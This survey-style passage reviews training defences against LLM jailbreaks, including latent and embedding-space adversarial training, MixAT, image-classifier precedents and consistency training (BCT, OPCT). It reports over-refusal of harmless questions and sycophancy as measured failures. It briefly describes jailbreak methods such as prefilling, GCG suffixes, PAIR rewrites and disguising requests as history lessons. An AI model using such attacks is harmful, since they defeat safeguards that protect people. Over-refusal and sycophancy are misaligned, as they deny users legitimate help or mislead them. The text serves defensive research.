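Latent adversarial training adds the perturbation δ later in the network, to activations instead of embeddings. Activations are the vectors the network computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. If a(x) is the activations at some layer for prompt x, and g is the rest of the network, the model computes g(a(x) + δ) instead of g(a(x)). Researchers hope that activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so that one perturbation can stand in for many differently worded attacks.

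Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used an untargeted version, in which the attack only pushes the model away from the desired answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead pushed the model towards a particular harmful answer. They perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit on δ, and only at the prompt's token positions. In their tests, the untargeted version was a much weaker defence against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

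Sheshadri and colleagues compared refusal training on plain requests with the same training plus attacks on both embeddings and hidden layers. These are the success rates for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs and scored with a StrongREJECT judge:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
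| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

Here, refusal training without attacks removed most of GCG's success, although it had failed to do so for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini. The two projects used different models, losses and training data, so it is unclear why their results differ. Given this disagreement, the CAPO experiment cannot show that fine-tuning without attacks is useless in general. But PAIR became more successful after refusal training without attacks, and only the version with internal attacks made it less successful.

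These rates depend heavily on the judge. Under HarmBench's judge, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 8B was 54.0%, not 8.9%. The comparison also does not separate the effects of hidden-layer and embedding attacks. For Llama 2 7B, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a model with embedding attacks alone, and adding hidden-layer attacks improved robustness on average.

With the internal attacks added, training took about nine times as many passes as refusal training. On Llama 2 7B, R2D2 took more than 700 times as many passes as this method and about 36 times as many GPU-hours. The trained Llama 3 model lost little general ability, with its MMLU score falling from 0.638 to 0.613. People could still jailbreak it by hand, for example by presenting a dangerous request as part of a school history lesson.

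He and colleagues reduced the computation further for text classifiers. They estimate that an eight-step attack takes about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training, so they searched for each perturbation on a smaller copy of the model and then applied it to the full model. The copy lacked a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of a model's weights. They multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient and kept the neurons with the largest totals. They also froze the full model and trained only a small correction to its activations, with about 0.01% as many parameters as the model.

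Together, these changes cut operations per training step by an average of 29.6% compared with ordinary latent adversarial training. But they made the classifiers less robust. GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 15% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 10% to 26% on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 14% to 33% on Pythia-1.4B. The copy can't be shrunk much further. On Pythia, removing half of the neurons instead of a quarter raised GCG's success rate to 89%, presumably because the perturbations found on the smaller copy no longer worked on the full model.

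### Whether the protection carries over to text

Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that robustness to embedding attacks extends to text attacks, based on a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of this size would produce with only four models. The models were all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, and GCG was the only text attack, so the correlation is weak evidence about other models and no evidence about PAIR.

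Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical reason why some protection should carry over. They analysed a simplified transformer that reads N solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. During training, an attack changes the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. At test time, an attacker instead changes the original inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each. Fu and Wang proved that the average worst-case error is at most

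C₁ × (1 + Mρ²/N²) × (Σσᵢ⁴) / (σₘᵢₙ⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σₘᵢₙ is the smallest. A larger ε in training makes the denominator larger and the limit on the error lower. This happens even though the training attacks changed embeddings and the test attack changes inputs.

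The proof gives an upper limit on the error, so the actual error does not necessarily fall as ε rises. The σᵢ also come from the trained model and may change with ε. Most importantly, the attacker in the proof makes small numerical changes, whereas PAIR can rewrite the entire request.

Fu and Wang also trained six real chat models with CAT and got more encouraging results. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.0–64.4% to 4.4–15.2%, but some of the models became much less useful. A judge preferred Mistral 7B's answers to an older OpenAI model's 91.0% of the time before training, but only 15.8% after. Qwen2.5 7B's win rate fell less, from 91.1% to 77.1%, while PAIR's success rate against it fell from 46.2% to 15.2%. CAT's protection can therefore carry over to readable attacks without making the model much less useful.

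The proof suggests that an embedding matrix with more even singular values should make a model more robust, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT's loss. With this change, Vicuna 7B kept more of its quality, scoring 65.1% instead of 36.7%, but PAIR's success rate was 16.0% instead of 7.8%. They also cut the weight of the safety terms from 0.5 to 0.1, which could explain both differences. Varying the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect, so the experiments give little support to this part of the theory.

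Dékány and colleagues found much less protection when they trained four models with CAT and tested them on 40 HarmBench requests:

| Model | GCG before → after CAT | PAIR before → after CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5% → 7.5% | 67.5% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% → 5% | 82.5% → 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 65% |

CAT again worked well against GCG, but PAIR still succeeded on more than half of the requests against every model. Individual PAIR results are noisy. When Dékány and colleagues ran the attack three times on the Zephyr model that Xhonneux and colleagues had released, it succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time. This noise could explain why the original test found a rate of only 10%, but it is unlikely to explain high rates on all four models in the table.

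Fu and Wang used different training settings and a different set of requests, so it is hard to say why their models resisted PAIR so much better. The results show that training on embedding attacks reliably protects against GCG's suffixes but only sometimes against rewritten requests. The "inpainting" attack that defeated an adversarially trained Llama 3 8B is further evidence of this weakness.

To address this weakness, Hu and colleagues, who include two of CAT's developers, still use embedding attacks but apply them to a wider range of prompts, generated with the kind of language model used for inpainting. They report substantially better robustness than earlier methods.

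### Starting from rewritten requests

MixAT (Dékány et al.) also widens the range of prompts. In half of the training batches, it rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority, and then runs the embedding attack on the rewritten request. In the other half, it runs the embedding attack on the original requests, as CAT does.

PAIR succeeded against the MixAT-trained models at most 7.5% of the time, although MixAT never used PAIR in training. Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, less than with CAT, because MixAT took fewer steps. GCG remained the most successful attack against most of these models, succeeding up to 22.5% of the time. Adding some GCG attacks to the training lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5% on the three models where Dékány and colleagues tried it, but made training several times more expensive.

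Dékány and colleagues also trained models using parts of the method. For each model, the table shows the share of requests for which at least one of their attacks worked and the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered.

| Training | Zephyr 7B: broken by at least one attack | Llama 3 8B: broken by at least one attack | Zephyr 7B: harmless questions answered | Llama 3 8B: harmless questions answered |
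|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Rewritten requests, no embedding attacks | 77.5% | 70% | 94.0% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 15% | 25% | 74.0% | 40.0% |

The models trained only on rewritten requests are a useful test of training without an attack loop, because the persuasion strategies are fixed and no algorithm searches for weaknesses in the current model. This training gave uneven protection against readable attacks and little against suffixes. On Zephyr, it cut the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable attacks, from 97.5% to 15% and caused little over-refusal, but GCG, which optimizes suffixes, still succeeded 55% of the time. On the larger Qwen2.5 32B, PAIR still succeeded 92.5% of the time.

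Over-refusal was much worse in the models trained with embedding attacks. All four models trained with CAT refused about half or more of XSTest's harmless questions, as did every model trained with MixAT except Zephyr. With MixAT, Zephyr answered between 62.8% and 88.4% of them across three training runs that differed only in their random seed.

In another experiment, Dékány and colleagues generated all of MixAT's training attacks against the original model instead of renewing them as the model changed. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. The models trained on fixed attacks were still less vulnerable than those trained with CAT, which constantly renews its attacks but starts only from plain requests. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only 40 requests, but they suggest that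 a varied set of attacks made in advance can protect a model better than a narrow range of attacks renewed throughout training.

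## Earlier attempts to do without attacks in image classifiers

Researchers tried to train robust image classifiers without attacks mostly between 2018 and 2020. The standard attack on these classifiers, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, much as CAT's attack does with embeddings. Each step takes a full forward and backward pass, so training on k-step attacks takes about k + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. Training this way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 53 GPUs about six days in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018).

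### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each category and converts the scores to probabilities. Kannan and colleagues tried adding three different penalties on logits to the training loss:

| Method | What the penalty discourages | Attacks in training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | Different logits for an image and its attacked version | Yes, PGD throughout |
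| Clean logit pairing | Different logits for two randomly chosen images | None, only random noise |
| Logit squeezing | Large logits | None, only random noise |

Adversarial logit pairing most resembles consistency training, because it trains the model to respond to an altered input as it does to the original. But it still ran attacks during training, so it saved no computation. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone.

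Clean logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the logits of two unattacked images, began as a control experiment. The images usually show different things, so there is no obvious reason to want similar logits for them. But on photographs of house numbers, it reached 39.1% accuracy under attack, not far below the 44.4% from adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues suspected that the penalty helped by keeping logits small, which stops the model from becoming overconfident. They tested this with logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits directly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it reached 86.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

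Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, offered a fuller explanation. If logits change roughly in a straight line near an image, the smallest change per pixel that switches the label from the correct category y to another category j is about

ε ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁

The numerator is the correct category's lead in logits, and the denominator is how fast an attack can reduce that lead. Adversarial training shrank both, but it shrank the denominator much more. Shafahi and colleagues therefore shrank the logits or the lead directly, hoping that the gradients would shrink too. Besides logit squeezing, they used label smoothing, which trains a model to give less certain answers. With ten categories, their strongest setting lowered the target probability for the correct category from 100% to 14.5% and raised each of the others from 0% to 9.5%.

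Neither penalty worked without random noise on the training images. A squeezed model trained with noise was 49.7% accurate under a 20-step attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model was 46.9% accurate and took about four times as much computation to train. The squeezed model was also more accurate on unattacked images.

### Results under stronger attacks

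Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model assigned 98.6% of images to the attacker's target category. Kannan and colleagues replied that the 27.9% accuracy they had reported came from different, unreleased models, so this test does not directly refute that figure.

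Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three penalties on models they trained themselves. They first ran PGD once with common settings, then strengthened it with more and larger steps and restarts from up to 10,000 random points per image on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under the first and the strongest attack.

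| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appeared more robust than adversarial training under the first attack but was much less robust under the strongest. Both penalties that used no attacks during training failed almost completely. Adversarial logit pairing kept some robustness on these two datasets, but the accuracy of a released model for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

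Neither re-evaluation covered the models that Shafahi and colleagues trained. In their own tests, 1,000 attack steps lowered the squeezed model's accuracy from 49.7% to 40.9%, and they acknowledged that the adversarially trained model was more robust. They also tried up to nine random restarts, but never combined these with the 1,000-step attack. Since Mosbach and colleagues needed both many steps and restarts to break the models they tested, the squeezed model's true accuracy under attack could be well below 40.9%.

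### Gradient masking

These models had become harder to attack with gradients, but they still made nearly as many mistakes. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it is easiest to see in a classifier that takes a single number instead of an image. Suppose the input is 0, the attacker may change it by up to 1 in either direction, and the classifier is wrong for anything above 0.8. If the loss rises steadily as the input goes from 0 to 1, the gradient at 0 is positive, so the attacker increases the number and reaches the error in a few steps.

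Suppose training makes the loss flat from −1 to 0.8, after which it jumps suddenly. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the attack never moves, and the classifier appears robust in a test although it makes exactly the same mistakes as before. An attacker who picks numbers at random instead of following the gradient has a 10% chance of finding the error on each try and an 88% chance within 20 tries.

Small bumps in the loss have a similar effect, because an attack climbs the nearest bump and stops at the top. Engstrom et al. and Mosbach et al. both found such bumps when they plotted the loss around images. Larger steps can carry an attack over the bumps, and with enough random restarts, some attacks begin on a slope that leads to an error.

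Many of these defences relied on gradient masking, which deprives attackers of usable gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues remained 47% accurate under attack.

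Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step attack, or an attacker without access to the model's weights beating one with access. One label-smoothed model in Shafahi and colleagues' appendix shows both signs. It was 33.9% accurate under the 20-step attack, but only 2.0% under a one-step attack and about 10% under black-box attacks. These figures differ so much from those for similar models that they could be an error. The absence of such signs isn't proof of robustness. An attack that does not use the model's gradients, run once per image, left Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed MNIST model 54.1% accurate, but they eventually reduced its accuracy to 5.0%.

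### Random noise with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because its robustness comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, trained a classifier on images with random noise and ran no attacks. To classify a new image, the method makes many noisy copies, labels each one, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no change to the image shorter than R can alter the result, where

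R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(97.7%) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(2.3%) about −2. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1.

If σ is 0.25 and 97.7% of noisy copies get the winning label, R is 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. An attacker could change 1,000 pixel values by nearly 4 on a 0–255 scale without affecting the label. The proof works because changing the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the new cloud still overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the winning label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). For a change of length 0.5, this is Φ(2 − 2), or 50%, the point at which the label could lose its majority.

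On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label at radius 0.5 for 49% of test images. The guarantee shifts much of the computation from training to inference, since each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds. Classifying an image without a certificate used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

A form of consistency training made the method more robust. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, added a penalty for giving different predictions to noisy copies of the same image. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.5:

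| Training | Average certified radius | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.525 | 4.6 hours |
| Noise and consistency penalty | 0.737 | 8.7 hours |
| Noise and attacks | 0.717 | 23.1 hours |

Consistency training slightly beat adversarial training here and took little more than a third of the time. On ImageNet it was slightly behind, with an average radius of 0.809 against 0.825. These results can't come from gradient masking, and they are good evidence that consistency training can replace attacks when random noise covers the changes an attacker may make.

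The guarantee does not extend to rewritten text. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different label. As with embedding attacks, swapping even one word is usually too large a change. A rewritten request can also differ in length from the original, so there may be no single vector of changes to measure. SmoothLLM adapts the voting idea to language models by randomly changing characters in copies of a prompt.

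### Smoother losses and cheaper attack loops

Other researchers tried to reproduce adversarial training's effect on the loss around each image. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved. They penalised curvature directly and reported robustness on par with adversarial training.

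*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses a related penalty:

λ |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)| + μ |δ·∇ℓ(x)|

The left-hand term measures how much the loss ℓ at a changed image differs from the gradient's prediction, and penalizing this difference discourages gradient masking. The right-hand term measures how steep the loss is. In the one-number example, the gradient at 0 predicts no increase, so the penalty is large if δ reaches past 0.8. But training still needs an inner loop, though one with fewer steps, to search for the δ with the largest difference.

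Reducing the computation in the attack loop proved easier than removing the loop. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced "free" adversarial training, which uses one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the attack. It repeats each batch several times so that the attack can develop, and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. On CIFAR-10, free training took 785 minutes, about the same as ordinary training, and reached 46.3% accuracy under attack. Standard adversarial training took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.5%. The method remains in use, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

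"Fast" adversarial training uses a single attack step that starts from a random change to the image. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reached 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes. Earlier work had reported 10 hours for free training and 80 hours for PGD training. Most of the speedup came from general improvements, such as a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same improvements, free and PGD training each took about 17 minutes.

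One-step training can also fail abruptly. When Wong and colleagues started the attack from the unchanged image, the model was 85.2% accurate on ordinary images and 0% accurate under PGD. They call this catastrophic overfitting because the model learns to resist only the one-step attack. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that free training is prone to it too, and uses a penalty that prevents it but slows training. *SORA* (2026) still lists it as a limitation of basic one-step training. The one-step version of CAPO carries a similar risk, though its resistance to GCG suggests it avoided the problem.

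### What carries over to language models

Of the lessons from image classifiers, the need for strong tests applies most directly to language models. GCG relies on gradients, so a language model that resists it may only have misleading gradients. A high success rate for PAIR would not prove this, because PAIR can make changes that GCG can't. A better check is to create GCG suffixes on another model and try them on the defended one. If they succeed more often than suffixes optimised against the defended model itself, its gradients are probably misleading. Results from Nasr and colleagues show that weak testing is still a problem for language models.

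The failure of clean logit pairing and logit squeezing is weaker evidence against consistency training for language models. Those penalties only made the classifier's outputs smaller or more alike, and the only altered images used in training had random noise added. Consistency training usually trains a language model on actual jailbreaks, so it is closer to adversarial logit pairing without running attacks during training.

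The second form of adversarial training that Athalye and colleagues tested is a partial precedent for using offline attack data. Its developers generated strong attacks on one model, added them to the training set of a second model, and used only one-step attacks while training it. The second model was 15% accurate under attack, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' model, even though the attacker could change its pixels only half as much.

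Random noise is the hardest part to transfer from images to text requests. Noise added to an image includes small changes in every direction, so consistency under noise protects against the small changes that an attacker chooses. No comparable noise covers the ways a request can be reworded, so the protection from consistency training depends on how well its wrappers represent the disguises attackers will try.

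## Training the model to treat a disguised request like the plain one

If a model refuses a plain harmful request, its refusal is also a suitable answer to the disguised version. Consistency training therefore doesn't require running attacks during training, only a set of disguises, or wrappers, that the developer collects beforehand. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes the model to answer the wrapped prompt with a stored answer to the clean prompt. On-policy consistency training (OPCT) has the model write new answers to the wrapped prompt throughout training and scores each answer by how likely it would have been given the clean prompt.

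### Origins in classifiers and sycophancy

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, used consistency to train classifiers with very few labelled examples. They altered unlabelled examples in ways that should not change the correct label, for instance by translating a film review into French and back into English. They then trained the classifier to make the same prediction for both versions, a technique known as consistency regularisation. For an example x and its altered copy x̂, training reduces

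−Σ p_θ̃(y | x) log p_θ(y | x̂)

where the sum runs over the possible labels y, and p_θ(y | x̂) is the probability that a classifier with weights θ gives to label y. θ̃ is a fixed copy of the current weights, so training moves the prediction for the altered copy towards the prediction for the original and not the other way round. With only 20 labelled film reviews and many unlabelled ones, the classifier got 4.2% of test reviews wrong. This was better than the best earlier model, which had trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

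The method assumes that alterations preserve the correct label. In their analysis, Xie and colleagues treat examples as points and connect two points if an alteration can turn one example into the other. A label can spread from a point to all those connected to it, but no further. By analogy, a refusal should spread only to disguises that resemble the training wrappers.

Researchers later applied the idea to language models. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, used it to make models respond more consistently to reworded instructions. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice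 questions and stored its reasoning and answers. They then added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, and fine-tuned the model to give its stored response anyway.

BCT reduced the effect of such suggestions by 86% on new kinds of question. A control, which fine-tuned the model on its own answers to prompts without suggestions, reduced it by only 28%, so most of the improvement came from pairing the two prompts. Chua and colleagues also tested eight kinds of misleading text or formatting that they had not used in training, such as worked examples with a wrong answer. BCT reduced their effect by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control.

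The improvement was smaller when the wrappers were less varied. When training used a single wording of the user's suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the average reduction on the eight other kinds of bias fell from 37% to 20%. BCT also did not make the model's answers more consistent when the question itself was reworded. PAIR and many other jailbreaks work by rewording the request, so BCT may not stop them, although the test involved only harmless questions.

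### How BCT works on jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues adapted BCT to jailbreaks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a harmful request as a clean prompt and store its answer.
2. Put the same request into several jailbreak wrappers and generate the model's answer to each.
3. Keep only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the stored refusal in response to the wrapped prompt.

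The fine-tuning reduces

−Σ log π_θ(y_t | wrapped)

where the sum runs over the tokens y_t of the stored refusal. π_θ(y_t | wrapped) is the probability that the model in training gives the token y_t after the wrapped prompt and the earlier tokens of the refusal. This is nearly the same as R2D2's toward loss. The differences are that R2D2 uses one fixed refusal sentence, while BCT uses the model's own refusals, and that R2D2 keeps renewing its attacks.

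Filtering the pairs keeps harmful answers out of the training targets and selects jailbreaks that work against the model. Training then made one pass over the remaining 830 to 1,330 pairs.

A developer probably has to repeat this filtering for each new model. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models, some of which differed only in their random seeds. They tried 91 jailbreak templates and found which one got past each model's refusals most often. When two models had the same data and safety training but different pretraining seeds, the same template worked best on both in only 27% of cases. A narrow set of wrappers chosen for one model could therefore miss the worst weaknesses of its successor.

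### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT on four open models from Google's Gemma family and on the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode turned off. They compared BCT with two other ways of fine-tuning on the same kind of data.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. The preferred answer was the model's refusal of the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its harmful answer to the wrapped prompt. The other method was ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers from an older model, for example training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

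BCT cut the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests that the researchers combined with jailbreaks, and from 47.2% to 8.4% on WildguardTest, a separate collection of jailbreak attempts. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the attack success rate averaged over these two tests. The second is the share of harmless requests answered, averaged over XSTest and a set of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

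| Model | No added defence | BCT | DPO | Older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% / 93.8% | 27.0% / 89.2% | 22.2% / 88.7% | 11.3% / 82.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% / 95.1% | 14.7% / 91.2% | 9.9% / 81.1% | 11.8% / 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% / 93.8% | 5.7% / 75.5% | 5.8% / 73.8% | 12.6% / 85.1% |

Gemini became much safer on these tests, but it refused 24.5% of harmless requests, up from 6.2%. The tradeoff was better for Gemma 3 27B, where attack success fell sharply and over-refusal rose only slightly. On the two Gemma 2 models, BCT cut the average attack success rate to about 10%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell by less than three percentage points.

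DPO and training on the older model's answers both left the Gemma 3 models less vulnerable than BCT did, but they also caused more over-refusal. The harmless tests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so small differences in those scores mean little. For example, the 95% confidence interval for BCT on Gemini runs from 66.5% to 83.8%.

These experiments do not show whether BCT matches adversarial training, because Irpan and colleagues did not train a comparison model with an attack loop. The test jailbreaks were also static, and some were of types the models had seen in training. The paper does not separate results for seen and unseen types, so it is unclear how much of the improvement carried over to new disguises.

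A later experiment found no benefit on one of the same models. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT on jailbreaks, and the attack success rate on ClearHarm went from 49% to 51%. Irpan's team had reported a fall from 76.4% to 11.0% for this model and dataset. The different starting rates suggest the two teams used different jailbreaks or judges, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, BCT's success seems to depend on details of the data and training.

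### Why BCT causes over-refusal

The training data may explain much of the over-refusal. After filtering, every example pairs a jailbreak wrapper with a refusal. A model can fit this data by ignoring the wrapper and responding to the request inside it, as the developer wants, or equally well by refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. Gemini's results suggest that it learned the second behavior, at least in part. Its answer rate fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on the WildJailbreak prompts, which are harmless but look like jailbreaks, and only from 89.5% to 77.9% on XSTest.

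One remedy for over-refusal would be to put harmless requests in the same wrappers and train the model to answer them normally. The DARWIN guard model became much less prone to over-refusal when its training included disguised harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues added no such data because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation, but they expect a suitable mixture to solve the problem. They also picked the version of each model that best balanced safety and helpfulness on separate validation tests. Other BCT settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

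The model may also learn to ignore parts of a prompt that it should follow. Chua and colleagues found a small effect of this kind on tasks that require repeating a user's mistake exactly, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. To preserve general instruction-following, they made half of the training data ordinary instructions with the model's own answers. The trained model scored 8.41 on the conversation test MT-Bench, compared with 8.35 before training and 8.25 when trained without the ordinary instructions.

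### Fresh and stale training answers

BCT generates its target answers with the same model it will train. Many developers instead reuse a fixed set of safe answers, which can go out of date. Irpan and colleagues call one form of this problem specification staleness. If a developer decides that the model should refuse more politely or allow more medical questions, a model trained on the old answers still learns the old policy. BCT avoids this problem as long as the model already follows the new policy on clean prompts, because the developer can use it to regenerate the answers.

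Training on answers from a weaker model can make the trained model less capable, a problem called capability staleness. In the sycophancy experiments, training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT left it at 89.1%. In the jailbreak experiments, training on an older model's answers left MMLU accuracy only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than BCT did, probably because the older models were just one generation behind.

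Gemini answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts after training on the older answers, compared with 73.1% after BCT. It was also more vulnerable to jailbreaks after training on the older answers, so the higher rate may reflect a different balance between safety and helpfulness. Fresh answers are clearly better than those from a much weaker model, but the evidence that they are better than a recent predecessor's is weak.

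### How OPCT works

BCT renews its answers once per training run. OPCT, which Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) introduced in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, renews them at every step. It starts with two identical copies of the model. One copy, the student, learns, while the other, the teacher, never changes. Each training step has three parts:

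1. The student writes one or more answers to the wrapped prompt.
2. The teacher computes how likely each token of those answers would have been if the prompt had been the clean one. It writes no answer itself.
3. Training makes the student's answers to the wrapped prompt more like those the teacher would give to the clean one.

For token t of an answer, the score is

δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | wrapped) − log π_T(y_t | clean)

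where π_θ is the student's probability and π_T the teacher's. Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. A positive δ_t means that the token was more likely after the wrapped prompt than the teacher would have made it after the clean one, so training makes the token less likely. A negative δ_t has the opposite effect.

Suppose the student's answer to a jailbreak begins "Sure, here". The first three rows of this table show invented probabilities for those tokens, and the last row shows another possible first token, which would start a refusal.

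| Token | Student, wrapped prompt | Teacher, clean prompt | δ_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.10 | log 7 = 1.95 |
| "," | 0.90 | 0.90 | log 1 = 0 |
| "here" | 0.50 | 0.40 | log 1.25 = 0.22 |
| "I" (start of a refusal) | 0.30 | 0.90 | log 0.33 = −1.10 |

Training strongly discourages "Sure", barely affects the next two tokens, and encourages "I" whenever the student samples it. If "Sure" and "I" are the only possible first tokens, the average δ is 0.7 × 1.95 − 0.3 × 1.10, or about 1.0. This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match.

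The small scores after "Sure" point to a possible weakness. The teacher's probabilities depend on the answer so far, and even a model that would refuse the clean prompt may tend to continue an answer that has started to comply. If so, the training signal falls mostly on the first few tokens, and the student learns little about how to recover once it has begun a harmful answer.

### Why fresh answers may generalise better

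Han and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on fixed answers tends to make a model memorise surface features of its training data. To see how this could happen, suppose the original model has 100 equally likely ways to phrase a refusal, and BCT stores one of them. Even if the model in training already refuses the wrapped prompt in the same 100 ways, with equal probability, it gives the stored wording a probability of 1%. The BCT loss is then −log 0.01, or about 4.6, so training continues to push the model towards that one arbitrary wording. OPCT gives no such push, because δ is zero for all 100 refusals.

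OPCT also trains the model on the answers it tends to write. In BCT, the model learns only how to continue a correct refusal, so if it starts an answer to a new jailbreak differently, it has had no training on what should follow. In OPCT, the student gets feedback on its own bad openings, although this helps only if the teacher would recover from them.

Results on sycophancy support the argument. Across three models, Han and colleagues found that users' wrong suggestions determined 15.4% of answers before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. Both methods used the same paired questions, but OPCT generated four answers per prompt and BCT only one, so fresh answers may not explain the whole difference.

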